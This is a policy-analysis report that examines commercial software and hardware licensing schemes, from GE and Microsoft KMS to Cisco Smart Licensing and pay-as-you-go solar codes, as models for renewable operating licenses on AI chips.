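GE's license server for production computers uses a renewable lease. A computer contacts the server about every four hours, and each successful contact resets its lease to 21 days, according to GE's *Local License Server Overview*. The computer can therefore keep working through an outage of more than 20 days, though users see warnings after ten days. The customer's administrator can set the lease from 7 to 54 days, according to GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period*. A regulator of AI chips would have to set the lease length itself, because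 a chip owner who expected to be refused renewal would choose the 54-day maximum.

GE's administrators can also revoke a lease at the server, for example to move the license from a broken computer to its replacement. If the old computer still works but is disconnected, it can presumably keep running the software until its lease ends, so two computers could use one license at the same time for up to three weeks.

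Offline licenses have caused faults of their own. Autodesk (2023) reported that its 2019 programs could freeze on a borrowed license if the laptop was online but could not reach the license server. They worked normally with no internet connection. Autodesk's *AutoCAD Civil 3D randomly closes due to losing the network license* (2023) describes another fault, in which a CAD program confused an old borrowed license with its current one, treated the license as expired and began shutting down. AI chip designers would need to test partial connections and leftover licenses as well as complete outages.

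### Dongles

A program locked to a dongle runs only while the dongle is plugged in. FlexNet can tie a license to a dongle's identifier, so an engineer can move the license to another computer by moving the dongle. An administrator can also plug the dongle into a license server, which makes the license available across the network. A license tied to a dongle, unlike a borrowed one, needs no expiry date to keep it from being in two places at once, as long as nobody copies the dongle.

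The drawback is that the customer depends on a small part that can break or go missing. US law generally prohibits bypassing software locks, but the government reviews exemptions every three years. These reviews contain some of the best evidence of how dongles fail. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights* (2003) describes a user who paid $12,000 for a program that would not run because its dongle was defective. The software company sent the user to a dealer, who did not answer the phone. An ambulance company's system crashed whenever it made a dial-up connection, and the makers of the software and the dongle had known about the fault for about two years without fixing it. Some vendors charged as much for a replacement dongle as for the program.

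A US immigration office in Nebraska used dongles whose manufacturer had gone out of business, and some had already failed. The office wrote that if the rest had failed too, production of travel documents would have stopped indefinitely.

The government allowed users to bypass a broken dongle that they could not reasonably repair or replace. By 2010 it had approved a similar exemption in all four of its reviews, and the software industry did not oppose the renewal. The Federal Register (2010) notice found no evidence that the exemption had harmed the market for dongle-protected software. That finding concerns a narrow legal exception and does not measure how often people copied working dongles.

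The exemption has never covered lost dongles, because a claim of loss is "easy to assert and virtually impossible to disprove". A regulator would face the same problem if an owner reported that a licensed AI chip had burned out or been lost and asked to transfer its license to another. The regulator could ask to see a burned-out chip, but not a lost one. It also could not let owners bypass a faulty lock, as the US government did for dongles, so it would have to guarantee prompt replacements for as long as the chips were in use.

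### Why professional buyers accept the terms

Floating licenses are inconvenient, but they save customers money because 100 engineers can share about 30 licenses. When Autodesk retired its multi-user subscriptions on February 7, 2023, and moved customers to licenses for named individuals, some objected to losing the shared pool, even though it had required them to run a license server. An AI chip license would not save customers money in this way.

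Vendors back up the lock with contracts and monitoring. Customers of Cadence, another maker of chip-design software, must accept a contract before they install its license manager, and the software can report unauthorized use to Cadence, which serves as a continuous audit. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, Cadence detected more than 200,000 unauthorized uses by a Chinese maker of robotic vacuums and its subsidiaries. Cadence sued them for breach of contract and for bypassing its license check. The companies argued that the US law against such bypassing does not apply abroad. A foreign owner of smuggled AI chips might try the same defense.

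Lawsuits show that some businesses evade license locks, including businesses that pay for other licenses, but not how many do. Synopsys accused Sunlune, a chip-design company that had licensed some Synopsys programs, of using counterfeit license keys more than 11,000 times, according to Midpage's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Sunlune Corporation* (2024). Internet Cases' *DMCA injunction against company accused of importing Iranian cracking tools* reports that a court granted a preliminary injunction against a customer that was licensed to use a program in China but allegedly bypassed the lock to use it in California.

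License checks cannot stop a vendor that chooses to supply a barred customer. Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over unlawful exports of chip-design tools to a restricted Chinese university. The Department of Justice says the conspiracy ran from February 2015 to April 2021 and involved Cadence's Chinese subsidiary. The case strengthens Petrie's argument against letting chip makers decide who receives an operating license.

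## Reactivation every 180 days: Windows and Office volume licensing

Microsoft introduced the Key Management Service (KMS) with Windows Vista in 2006. Under KMS, an office computer running Windows can go almost six months without contacting its license server before anything happens, whereas many engineering programs stop within about two hours of losing contact. When activation lapsed, Vista originally locked users out of the desktop, but since 2008 Windows has shown them reminders instead.

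### A host inside the organization

Large organizations buy Windows under volume agreements that cover many computers. In an interview published by Microsoft (2006), Cori Hartje of the company's anti-piracy program said that before Vista, counterfeiters often used product keys stolen from these customers. Key Management Service (KMS) reduces that risk by keeping the secret key on a few servers instead of on every computer.

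In the process that Microsoft's *Plan for volume activation* describes, an administrator installs the secret key on one computer, the KMS host, and activates the host with Microsoft online or by phone. The organization's other computers have only a generic key, which need not be secret because it is useless without a host. Each computer finds the host on the local network and sends it a single packet. The host replies with the number of computers that have recently requested activation, and if the number is high enough, the computer activates for 180 days.

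According to Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning*, the count must reach 25 before desktop versions of Windows activate, and five before server versions and volume editions of Office do. Petri's *Unlocking the Power of Microsoft KMS* explains that Microsoft set the minimum mainly to discourage individuals from running a host for a handful of machines. Microsoft originally counted only physical computers but now counts virtual machines too, so a count of 25 no longer shows that an organization has 25 physical computers.

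The minimum can also prevent paying customers from renewing activation. The host counts only computers that have contacted it in the past 30 days, so if an office with 26 desktops retired two, the other 24 could not renew. Microsoft's *Appendix B*, a troubleshooting guide for Vista, lists a low count among the common problems and warns that it might cause activated computers to lapse.

### 173 days without contact

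An activated computer tries to renew its 180-day license every seven days, so it can lose contact with the activation server for up to 173 days (180 − 7) without missing the deadline. If a renewal attempt fails, the computer tries again every two hours, so it should renew soon after the connection returns.

A 180-day period gives Microsoft almost twice as much protection against outages as it gives IBM for its mainframe records, because Windows tries to renew every week, while IBM waits 90 days.

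After day 180, Windows allows another 30 days before it treats the license as lapsed, according to Microsoft's *KMS Activation Timing and Discovery*. With this grace period, a computer can survive an outage of 203 days and run for at most 210 days after its last renewal. BizTech (2007) told administrators that they did not need a backup host because they could reinstall a failed one within six months. Microsoft now recommends at least two hosts for networks with more than 50 computers. A backup is most useful for new computers, which do not yet have a 180-day activation.

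If AI chips were licensed on the same terms, an owner could keep computing for up to seven months after a regulator declined to renew the license.

A KMS host, however, activates any computer whose version of Windows matches its key, once enough computers have requested activation. The 180-day limit mostly affects machines that leave the network, which can include honest users' laptops as well as stolen ones. As more people worked from home, Microsoft advised organizations to reconsider how to keep computers activated that could not reach the office host.

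### Computers that cannot reach a host

Microsoft offers two main alternatives to KMS. One uses Active Directory, the system in which many organizations register their computers and users. The administrator stores a signed activation object in the directory, and each registered computer checks the signature before activating itself. This method has no minimum number of computers, but each one still has to connect to the organization's network at least every 180 days.

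The other is the Multiple Activation Key (MAK), which activates each computer permanently. Microsoft recommends it for computers that rarely or never connect, and for isolated networks with too few machines for KMS. The computer can contact Microsoft directly, or a user can activate it by phone. An administrator can also activate many computers together. Microsoft's *Activate clients running Windows* describes a software tool that collects an installation ID from each machine, sends the IDs to Microsoft and installs the confirmation IDs that come back.

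| Method | Who activates the computer | Duration | Minimum number of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMS | The organization's host | 180 days | 25 desktops, or 5 servers |
| Active Directory | The organization's directory | 180 days | None |
| MAK | Microsoft | Permanent | None |

The MAK procedure closely resembles Petrie's procedure for air-gapped AI chips, except that the chips' owner would have to repeat it for every renewal. Microsoft's isolated customers avoid this work because their licenses never expire. A regulator could not offer the same terms, because it would most need licenses to expire at sites it cannot reach.

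### A host that counts but sets no limit

A single KMS host can activate an unlimited number of computers. It normally keeps records of only the 50 most recent, twice the required minimum, so its count would be the same on a network of 60 computers as on one of 6,000. After its own activation, the host sends nothing to Microsoft, including this list.

Microsoft limits each key to activating six hosts, though a customer who needs more can ask for an exception. This does little to limit the number of computers, because one host could serve them all.

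The number of copies a customer may use therefore depends on its contract. Hartje said that Microsoft does not use activation to bill volume customers. Microsoft's *Volume Activation 2.0 Frequently Asked Questions* makes customers responsible for every activation their hosts perform and forbids them to leave a host open to the internet. To check for excess copies, Microsoft would have to audit the customer, and the host might not help much. Its event log records activations but can overwrite old entries when full, and Microsoft tells customers that they do not need to back up the host's data.

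MAKs limit activations, but only loosely. Microsoft sets the number of activations as a percentage of the licenses the customer bought, so the two figures may not match. Reinstalling Windows can use up activations, and customers who run out can ask Microsoft for more.

Microsoft could have built a cap into KMS, since license servers for engineering software already lend licenses from a fixed pool. A regulator that let a data center run its own license server would need such a cap and a count of licensed chips that it could verify. If the server worked like a KMS host, the regulator would know that the data center had a license server but not how many AI chips the server had licensed.

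### A locked desktop

In the first version of Vista, a computer that found no KMS host in its first 30 days, or went 210 days without renewing, entered reduced-functionality mode. The user saw four options related to activation in place of the desktop, and Windows logged them off after an hour. Everything worked again once the computer activated.

Before Vista went on sale, an interviewer asked Hartje whether this amounted to turning off people's PCs. She replied that Microsoft's technology "cannot and will not turn off your computer" and that users would still have a web browser. A browser alone would have been little help to someone whose work depended on other programs.

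Vista had a second check, called validation, in which Microsoft's servers tested whether a computer's copy of Windows was genuine. On a Friday afternoon in August 2007, the servers began rejecting genuine copies. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that someone had installed unfinished code on them by mistake. Microsoft reversed the change within 30 minutes, but this fixed only activation, and its monitoring did not show that validation was still failing. Validation failed for almost 20 hours in all. Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007) reports that fewer than 12,000 systems were involved.

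The affected computers lost some features, including Vista's more elaborate graphics and some of its spyware protection, but did not enter reduced-functionality mode. A software consultant in Germany commented that he had accused his son and a friend of his daughter of stealing his license key. He then spent two hours on the phone and online trying to fix the problem, and nobody he spoke to knew about it.

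Microsoft had prepared for ordinary outages by having validation treat every copy as genuine when its servers were unreachable. This did not help in August because the servers were reachable but returned wrong results. A regulator could not use this rule for AI chips, since an owner could then get permission by disconnecting from the network.

Petrie's AI chip would handle a wrongly rejected request better, because it could keep running until its current license ran out. The long license periods in KMS offer the same protection, but a separate check that acts immediately on a rejection removes that protection.

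### Reminders instead

In December 2007 Microsoft announced that it would remove reduced-functionality mode from Vista in Service Pack 1, a large update due early the next year, and leave it out of Windows Server 2008. Mike Sievert, who ran Windows marketing, said in an interview published by Microsoft (2007) that the change was based on feedback from customers and partners, and he called reminders a proven way to combat piracy. He did not mention the August failure. Microsoft's server team also cited customer feedback.

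Sievert said that Vista's piracy rate was less than half that of its predecessor, Windows XP, which might suggest that Microsoft had room to be more lenient. He based the comparison partly on how often copies failed validation, which would not count pirated copies that passed. Microsoft reduced the penalty for a lapsed license, but it also used Service Pack 1 to disable two common ways of avoiding activation.

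According to Microsoft's *Taking the next step with Windows Vista SP1*, users who logged in without a valid activation instead saw a message asking them to activate Windows, and they had to wait 15 seconds before they could dismiss it. Windows then turned the desktop background black. Users could choose another background, but Windows changed it back to black every hour.

Almost everything else continued to work. Microsoft's *Volume Activation 2.0 Changes for Windows Server® 2008 and Windows Vista® SP1* lists only two other exceptions. The computer could no longer get certain optional updates, and if it was a KMS host, it could not activate or renew other computers. Microsoft was therefore lenient with a lapsed computer unless other computers depended on it for their licenses.

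The milder penalty limited the damage when Microsoft made another mistake. On January 8, 2019, a change to its servers caused some Windows 7 computers to report that they were not genuine, even though they had activated through their organization's own KMS host. Microsoft reversed the change after 18.5 hours, according to its *Activation failures and (not genuine) notifications around January 8, 2019*. Users saw warnings and a black desktop, whereas the original Vista penalty would have kept them from working. The affected computers all had an update that Microsoft generally advised organizations using KMS not to install. On some, the warnings continued after Microsoft fixed its servers, and administrators had to remove the update and reactivate Windows.

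Cisco later made a similar retreat with its network equipment. Reminders may be enough for a vendor, which can have reasons to tolerate some unlicensed copies. They would be almost useless on AI chips, because an owner who had been refused a license by a regulator would ignore them, and few people look at a data center server's desktop. A regulator could still use them to warn owners before a chip stopped working.

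### Imitation hosts

Imitation KMS hosts, which activate Windows for people who have not paid for it, have existed for years and are easy to find. CNews' *Microsoft убивает самый простой способ пиратской активации Windows* (2026) reports that people in Russia use this kind of activation on a mass scale, though there is no reliable count of users worldwide. Windows Central's *Microsoft takes out the trash* reports that criminals have distributed copies of activation tools with malware added.

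Microsoft's November 2025 security updates blocked one popular KMS workaround, but imitation hosts continued to work. On July 22, 2026, Microsoft announced that a KMS host will have to prove its identity using its Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most recent computers. TechSpot's *Microsoft is using TPM chips to crack down on pirated Windows activations* explains that this will show both that Microsoft has verified the host's hardware and that nobody has tampered with it.

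The new check applies to an organization's KMS servers and not to individual PCs, according to Notebookcheck's *Windows 11*, which corrected some early reports that unlicensed copies of Windows 11 would soon stop working. Windows Server 2025 was due to start showing administrators in August 2026 whether their KMS servers were ready, and the check becomes mandatory with the next long-term release of Windows Server, according to Petri's *Microsoft to Add TPM-Based Attestation to Secure Windows KMS Activation*. TechSpot expects that the check could end activation through imitation KMS servers, but also mentions a newer tool that can allegedly bypass Windows activation entirely.

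Alex Kochis, a Microsoft product manager, wrote in the comments on *Evolving WGA* (2007) that he would like to see more secure methods and that "hardware based would be good", but that Microsoft had to weigh them against cost, complexity and customers' experience. Microsoft announced a hardware check for KMS hosts almost 19 years later.

A regulator of AI chips would find it hard to add such a check later, because chips already in use would accept the old kind of license server until their owners updated them, and owners who relied on imitation servers would have reason not to. Petrie's design avoids this by having every chip verify the regulator's signature from the start. If a regulator also let companies run their own license servers, it could require those servers to prove their identity in hardware, as Microsoft now plans to do, but it would need to build that requirement into the first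 chips it licensed.

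## From enforced check-ins to usage reports: Cisco Smart Licensing

Microsoft replaced its lockout with reminders. Cisco, which makes routers and switches for company networks, went further in 2020. It stopped requiring most of its equipment to check in with a license server and instead asked customers to report their use afterwards. It still requires a license check before customers can use fast encryption, because US export controls restrict who may receive it. In this case, a commercial license serves a government rule, as an AI chip license would.

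### A request every 30 days

Under Cisco's older system, each license belonged to one device, and the customer activated it with a separate key. Kitty Cheeks, who managed Cisco's customer survey program, wrote that customers' ratings of software licensing were getting worse. Cisco responded with Smart Licensing, which puts a customer's licenses in a pool that all its devices share. A manager at Verizon told Cheeks that this made life much easier, because the whole team could now see every license.

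A white paper that Cisco updated in July 2026 describes how a device joined the scheme.

1. An administrator created a token on Cisco's licensing website and entered it on the device. The token identified the customer, and one token could register many devices.
2. The device sent Cisco the token, its product type and its serial number. Cisco returned an identity certificate that lasted a year, and the device renewed it every six months.
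3. The device sent a list of the licenses it was using. It repeated this every 30 days, and whenever its use changed.
4. Cisco checked whether the customer's pool held enough licenses for all its devices. Its reply was valid for 90 days.

Authorizations lasted 90 days and devices requested renewal every 30 days, so a device that lost contact had 60 to 90 days before its authorization ran out. After a failed request, the device tried again every 23 hours. Cisco chose that interval so that the attempts would fall at a different time each day.

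Pooling made it harder to locate unlicensed use. If a customer with 100 licenses used 101, Cisco classed every device using that type of license as out of compliance, because no license belonged to a particular device. A regulator that pooled AI chip licenses would know that an owner had exceeded its limit, but not which chip to switch off.

Missing a deadline had little effect on most of Cisco's hardware.

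| State | Cause | Effect on most hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The device has not registered | Works for 90 days of use, except for export-controlled features |
| Out of compliance | The pool has too few licenses | Keeps working and logs an error every week |
| Authorization expired | 90 days without a successful request | Keeps working and logs an error every week |
| Certificate expired | A year without renewing the certificate | Returns to evaluation and must register again |

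Catalyst switches kept their features even after the evaluation period ended, according to Cisco's *Troubleshoot Smart Licensing on Catalyst Platforms*. A few products, mostly ones sold only as software, stopped customers from adding features. Virtual routers, programs that do a router's job on an ordinary server, could be stricter. Lost in Transit's *Modifying Maximum Throughput of Catalyst8000v* (2022) describes how engineers once had to install a license before they could raise the speed limit. Cisco probably earned most of its money from a physical router when it sold the box, whereas a virtual router brought in nothing until someone paid for the software.

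Cisco also returned a device's licenses to the pool after 90 days without contact. The old device usually kept working, so two devices could then run on the same license. Lumerical's license server avoids this by waiting until the old computer has locked before returning its license to the pool.

### Sites that could not connect

Customers such as banks and government offices often do not want their network equipment to contact an outside company. They could instead run their own license server, which Cisco provided free. Devices sent this server the same requests they would have sent to Cisco. About once a month, the server exchanged data with Cisco, either over the internet or through files that an administrator transferred.

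A site that could not use a server could reserve licenses instead. The device produced a request code, an administrator entered it on Cisco's website, and the website returned an authorization code for that device. The device then needed no further contact. Cisco recommended the local server for sites with more than about 30 devices, because every change to a reservation took manual work.

To free a reserved license, the administrator canceled it on the device, which then produced a confirmation code. Cisco released the license only after receiving that code. Lenovo's instructions for moving an Intel On Demand license had no such step. A regulator could ask for a similar code before moving an operating license from one working AI chip to another, but a burned-out chip could not produce one.

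### What customers objected to

Cisco engineer Murugan Perumal later listed the scheme's main problems. Devices needed a constant internet connection, local servers added costs, and reservations suited only air-gapped networks. Customers whose networks fit none of these options had to run their devices unregistered even after buying the licenses, so an unregistered device was weak evidence that its owner had not paid.

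Network engineers raised further objections in the comments on Cisco's *Introduction to Smart Licensing*, the post that announced the scheme's replacement. One accepted that a firewall needs internet access for security updates but saw no reason to connect an office switch just to check its license. Customers with two or three devices complained that the system was too complicated. The first engineer also reported that customers felt unsafe because whoever controlled their licensing account could delete or disable it. A regulator's license database would carry this risk on a larger scale, since an intruder might be able to block renewals for many owners at once.

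Ordinary mistakes could also cause failures. A device whose clock was too far off might not register, and one that had not saved its security key could lose its license status when it restarted.

The repair company iFixit objected that Smart Licensing made equipment harder to resell. A license used to go with the hardware, but a pooled license stays in the seller's account. A regulator of AI chips would want this effect, because each new owner would then need the regulator's approval.

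### Reporting after use

Cisco announced the new system, Smart Licensing Using Policy, in December 2020. Customers can use most features as soon as they install a device, with no registration or evaluation period. Sujay Patankar, another Cisco engineer, described the approach as "trust-but-verify". Cisco later compares what customers have used with what they bought, and those who have used more than they bought can buy more licenses.

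Cisco's *Information About Smart Licensing Using Policy* lists the default deadlines. A customer with a subscription reports every 90 days. A customer with a permanent license reports within 90 days of a change in use, and doesn't have to report regularly if nothing changes. One that bought through a distributor or partner must also send a first report within a year. Patankar described the 90-day window for reporting changes as suggested but not mandatory.

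Each device keeps a timestamped record of the licenses it uses. At intervals it closes the record, signs it so that Cisco can detect later changes, and starts a new one. A connected device can send its report straight to Cisco or through a local server. At an air-gapped site, an administrator copies the report to a USB drive and uploads it from another computer. Cisco replies with an acknowledgment, which the administrator carries back to the device. The device can then delete the report. An acknowledgment can also contain new reporting deadlines or authorization codes.

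An AI chip regulator could not use such reports in place of a license, because a chip owner could finish a prohibited training run before the next report was due. The reports could still serve as the proof of use that Petrie recommends.

### What Cisco gave up

Cisco made the change to simplify installation, satisfy customers' security policies and reduce their running costs. It published no figures for the revenue it expected to gain or lose. The change is consistent with the view that compulsory check-ins cost more than they earned, but Cisco gave up little enforcement, because most of its hardware had already kept working without a valid license. Customers had been doing the administrative work of a strict scheme, while Cisco got little of the protection.

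The check-ins also produced unreliable information, because Cisco could not use them to distinguish customers who had not paid from those who could not connect. An AI chip regulator would similarly struggle to identify owners who refused to comply if many approved owners found its renewal procedure impractical.

### The code for fast encryption

Under US rules, Cisco needs a government export license to supply some products, typically ones that encrypt data at high speed, to certain buyers. Cisco describes these buyers as, roughly, governments and militaries in emerging-market countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, sets stricter conditions for powerful network equipment. For products that connect distant sites, BIS's *Network infrastructure* puts the threshold at 250 megabits per second of encrypted traffic. To export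 such a product under the usual exception for encryption, a company must ask BIS to classify it and must report sales twice a year, according to BIS's *License Exception ENC*.

Many models in Cisco's Catalyst 8000 router family are limited to the same 250 Mbps in each direction until they have an authorization code for a High Security license. The code also removes a limit on the number of encrypted connections. On one Catalyst 8300 model, it raises the maximum combined speed from 500 Mbps to 5,000 Mbps. On some Catalyst switches, customers cannot turn on certain kinds of encryption without the code.

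Cisco checks for export restrictions when a customer sets up a licensing account and screens the parties again when the customer places an order. If the customer orders the license with the router and supplies its account details, the factory installs the code. Otherwise, the router can request the code from Cisco over the internet, or an administrator can transfer the request and the code as files. The customer then sets the higher speed and restarts the router. The code works only on that router, and the license never expires, according to Cisco's *Available licenses*.

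Cisco did not allow export-controlled features during the old 90-day evaluation period either, because it could not confirm who was operating the device. An AI chip regulator would have the same reason to withhold a grace period from new chips, but it could grant one to chips whose owners it had already approved.

The code itself brings in little money. In *Cisco U.S. Export Restriction Compliance*, the British reseller Stone Group listed the license at £1.10 before tax. But Cisco may lose a router sale if it refuses a customer, so it has some of the conflict of interest that Petrie saw in chip makers.

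BIS's network infrastructure category also includes software and components that activate the encryption, so its rules cover the means of unlocking a router as well as the router itself. A government that let companies ship AI chips with dormant capacity could likewise control the licenses that unlock that capacity.

### Where the check falls short

Cisco checks the customer only once, and the license is permanent and tied to the router, so a smuggler who obtained an activated router could presumably keep using its fast encryption. A renewable operating license is meant to fix the same weakness in export controls on AI chips. Cisco's guides give no figures for refusals or evasion, so they do not show how well the check works.

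A missing code can also interrupt a network when a switch fails. Customers can connect several Catalyst 9300X switches to work as one, with a standby that takes over if the active switch fails. If only the active switch has a code, the standby restarts when it takes over. Cisco warns that if the switch that takes charge after the restart has no code either, the whole group loses the restricted encryption. The equipment logs a daily warning about the unlicensed standby, and Cisco recommends a second license. An AI company would similarly need licenses for its spare chips before it had to use them.

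Cisco avoids this problem in some larger switches by tying the license to the chassis, so two control modules in the same chassis share it.

Cisco checks its customers because of the export rules, but the rules do not seem to require a lock in every device. On Catalyst 8500 routers, the license is needed only for compliance, and the router runs at full speed without it. For some products, Cisco considers its checks on the account and the order sufficient.

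### Enforcement returns on new routers

Cisco has since brought back advance authorization for ordinary commercial licenses on one product line. Its 8000 Series Secure Routers come with a permanent basic license that limits encrypted traffic to 250 Mbps, and customers who want more buy a subscription. Since version 17.18.1a of the operating system, a router running on its own stays at 250 Mbps until Cisco confirms that the customer's account contains the right license, according to Cisco's licensing guide. Under the previous version, the customer could remove the limit by changing a setting and restarting the router.

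These routers do not need the separate High Security license. The guide gives no reason, but the new check also requires a customer to have a licensing account before going above 250 Mbps, so it may serve the same purpose.

Cisco stopped issuing new license reservations when it introduced usage reports, but it offers them again for these routers to accommodate disconnected sites. Cisco can install the reservation code at the factory, and the router accepts it without contacting Cisco.

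Cisco's 2020 move away from enforcement was therefore not permanent. The company seems to have decided that enforcement was worthwhile on new hardware, where an unlicensed router still works at a basic speed and customers have no older routine to give up.

In a July 2026 presentation, Cisco (2026) still called licensing "a top customer challenge" and introduced License Central, which combines several of its licensing tools. By then, most Cisco features had worked without prior authorization for more than five years, so much of customers' remaining difficulty probably comes from managing accounts and records. AI chip owners would have to do this work as well as renew their licenses.

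## Codes typed in by hand: pay-as-you-go solar systems

IBM and Cisco make special arrangements for customers whose machines cannot connect, such as carrying files on a USB drive. Sellers of pay-as-you-go solar systems routinely handle renewals offline. A household without grid electricity takes home a small solar panel, a battery and some lamps, and pays for them in installments. Each payment produces a numeric code, which someone in the household types on a keypad, and the system then works for the days paid for. When the days run out, the battery stops supplying power until someone enters the next code.

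The *Global Off-Grid Solar Market Report* (2026), from the industry trade association GOGLA, counts 5.11 million pay-as-you-go solar kits sold in 2025. That was 48% more than in 2024 and, for the first time, about as many as companies sold for cash. The count covers only the 29 manufacturers that reported sales, and it includes some kits with a pay-as-you-go lock that distributors may have sold outright. It does not separate kits that take typed codes from kits that receive permission over the mobile phone network.

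A networked kit has to be within phone coverage when the customer pays, according to Power Africa's *PAYGO Guide for Off-Grid Energy Companies* (2022). With a typed code, only the phone needs coverage, so a customer can pay in a market town, write down the code and enter it at home.

### What a nine-digit code contains

In the industry's early years, a few companies controlled the locking technology, each with its own closed system. Distributors therefore needed separate stocks of otherwise identical kits, according to the podcast Open Energy Access. OpenPAYGO Token is an open alternative, so anyone can read how it works.

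EnAccess's *Requirements for OpenPAYGO Tokens* calls for nine-digit codes, because customers make fewer mistakes with short ones. Devices with only four keys use 15-digit codes. One code can unlock up to two years of power, and the device needs just 8 KB of spare program memory to check it.

At the factory, the manufacturer gives each device a starting code and a secret key, and the seller's server gets a copy of both. The key can be unique to the device or shared by a batch. Sharing a key is riskier because one leak would expose every device in the batch. The server numbers the codes it issues, and the device records the highest number it has accepted.

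EnAccess' *Setting up OpenPAYGO Tokens* gives the calculation for a new code.

1. The server adds the number of days to the last three digits of the starting code, subtracting 1,000 if the sum exceeds 999. A starting code of 123456789 and a payment for 50 days give 123456839.
2. It puts this number and the secret key through a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. The result is another number of up to nine digits.
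3. It replaces the last three digits of the result with the last three from step 1, so that the device can still read the number of days.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has done them once for the first code, twice for the second, and so on.

The device reads the number of days from the last three digits and then does the same calculation from its own starting code. If it finds a match among the next 30 code numbers, it adds the days and raises its count to the number that matched. It ignores matches at or below its current count, so a used code does nothing.

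### A toy version with three-digit codes

Suppose codes have three digits and only the last one carries the days. The starting code is 234 and the secret key is 51. As a stand-in for the one-way function, square the previous number, add the key and keep the last three digits. (Real systems need a much stronger function.)

For a three-day payment, the last digit becomes 4 + 3 = 7, so the calculation starts from 237. Since 237² + 51 = 56,220, the function gives 220, and changing the last digit back to 7 makes the first code 227. Doing the same to 227 gives 587.

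| Code number | If worth 3 days | If worth 5 days |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 227 | 179 |
| 2 | 587 | 099 |
| 3 | 627 | 859 |
| 4 | 187 | 939 |

The customer first pays for three days and types 227. The device subtracts 4 from 7 to get three days. It then starts from 237 and reaches 227 at the first step, so it adds three days and sets its count to 1.

The customer then pays for five days, but the text message containing 099 never arrives. The next payment, for three days, produces 627. The device works through 227, 587 and 627, finds the match at the third step and sets its count to 3, so the new code works even though the previous one was never entered. If the missing message arrives later, the device will refuse 099, because that was code number 2 and the count is already at 3. The seller would have to issue a new code for those five days.

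A customer who changed 627 to 629 to claim five days would also fail, because 629 is not one of the five-day codes the device would check.

### Guessing and tampering

In the real system, a customer guessing a code for a particular number of days has about a million possibilities for the other six digits. Thirty of them are valid at any time, so each guess has a 1 in 33,333 chance of working. EnAccess' *Security Audit Report* recommends a one-minute wait after the first wrong code, doubling with each further mistake up to 512 minutes. It estimates that with these waits, even a machine entering codes automatically would need about 16 years for a 50% chance of success. Treating each guess as independent gives about 22 years.

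If the device accepted only the next 10 codes, guessing a valid one would take three times as long. But a customer who lost 10 codes in a row could not use the eleventh.

*Open Source PAYGO Token Security Audit* (David, 2019) concludes that the main risk is tampering with the hardware. It considers this very unlikely for cheap devices, because a skilled technician usually has to modify each one, but more realistic for expensive devices. The audit assumes products worth roughly $10 to $1,000. An AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so by the same reasoning tampering is a more realistic risk for AI chips. The audit was less independent than EnAccess's introduction to it suggests. David wrote the first version while working for Solaris Offgrid, the system's developer, and an outside specialist then reviewed and amended it.

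OpenPAYGO has a weakness that Petrie's AI chip would avoid. Each solar device stores the secret that the server uses to create codes, whereas Petrie's chip would store only a public key, which cannot create licenses. The solar industry accepts this weakness because people have to type the codes, and a common type of digital signature would be about 155 digits long.

Another manufacturer, OVES (Omnivoltaic), uses 21-digit codes. Its *Token Gen Protocol* is based on S/Key, a published scheme for one-time passwords. The code generator uses a one-way function to make a chain of 100,000 numbers from a secret seed, then releases them in reverse order. The device stores the last number it accepted, and a new code is valid if the function turns it into that number. Reading the device's memory would not reveal future codes, but customers have to type more than twice as many digits.

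### Counting days without knowing the date

An OpenPAYGO device's clock only has to count seconds steadily, ideally drifting by less than six hours a year. A backup battery can keep it running when someone disconnects the main one. Because the device does not need the correct date or time, it avoids the clock disagreements that stop Nvidia's license server from issuing leases. The clock uses up paid days even when nobody is using the device, unlike the cycle counter in Petrie's 2024 design.

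Codes can remove days as well as add them. One of EnAccess's sample codes cuts a device's remaining time from 30 days to seven. But someone has to type such a code in, and a customer in a dispute with the seller has no reason to. In practice, the seller can only refuse to issue the next code, so a customer who has paid for a month can use the device until the month ends.

A household's ability to withstand a failure at the seller's end also depends on how far ahead it has paid. In February 2024, sellers using software from Angaza could not retrieve codes for Omnivoltaic devices. Angaza's *Unable to Retrieve Keycodes for Omnivoltaic Devices* (2024) warned at one point that the problems would last several more days. A household that had paid two weeks ahead might not have noticed, but one that paid daily could have lost its light for the night even if it had the money to pay.

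Angaza asked sellers not to keep generating reset codes because doing so could make the problem worse. OVES's *Comprehensive Guide to Pay-As-You-Go* explains that unnecessary resets put the product out of sync with the code generator, and it allows no more than five resets over a product's payment plan. Copying codes by hand also causes errors, and PaygOps, which makes software for these sellers, is promoting an alternative that does not require customers to write anything down.

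After the last installment, the seller issues a code (OVES calls it the Free Code) that unlocks the device permanently. The household then owns a solar system that needs nothing from the seller. OpenPAYGO also has a code that switches the lock back on, so a household can use a paid-off device as security for another loan.

### An experiment with the lock

Fenix International, then the largest seller of solar home systems in Uganda, made loans of this kind. If a borrower missed a payment, the system locked until they paid again. *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021) used these loans to test how much the lock affects repayment.

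In May 2019 the researchers sent text messages to 27,081 customers who had paid off their solar systems, and 3,300 were interested in a loan of 300,000 Ugandan shillings (about $81) for school fees. Borrowers paid a deposit of about $13, had seven free days of light and then owed 3,000 shillings a day for 100 days. The researchers divided the interested customers at random into four groups.

- The secured group got an offer under which a missed payment would lock the solar system.
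- The unsecured group got the same offer without the lock.
- The surprise group got the secured offer, but learned after accepting it that the lock would not apply.
- The control group got no offer.

After 200 days, 66% of secured borrowers had repaid in full, compared with 47% of unsecured borrowers, so the lock reduced default by 19 percentage points. The published version, *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2024), reports that the lock also raised the lender's rate of return by 49 percentage points.

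After 150 days, secured borrowers had repaid 70% of what they owed on average, and unsecured borrowers 57%. Members of the surprise group had accepted the lock but did not face it, so comparing them with the secured group isolates the incentive to pay, which accounted for about 9 points of the 13-point gap. Comparing them with the unsecured group shows whether the prospect of a lock had put off people who were unlikely to repay. That effect accounted for the rest of the gap, but it was too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

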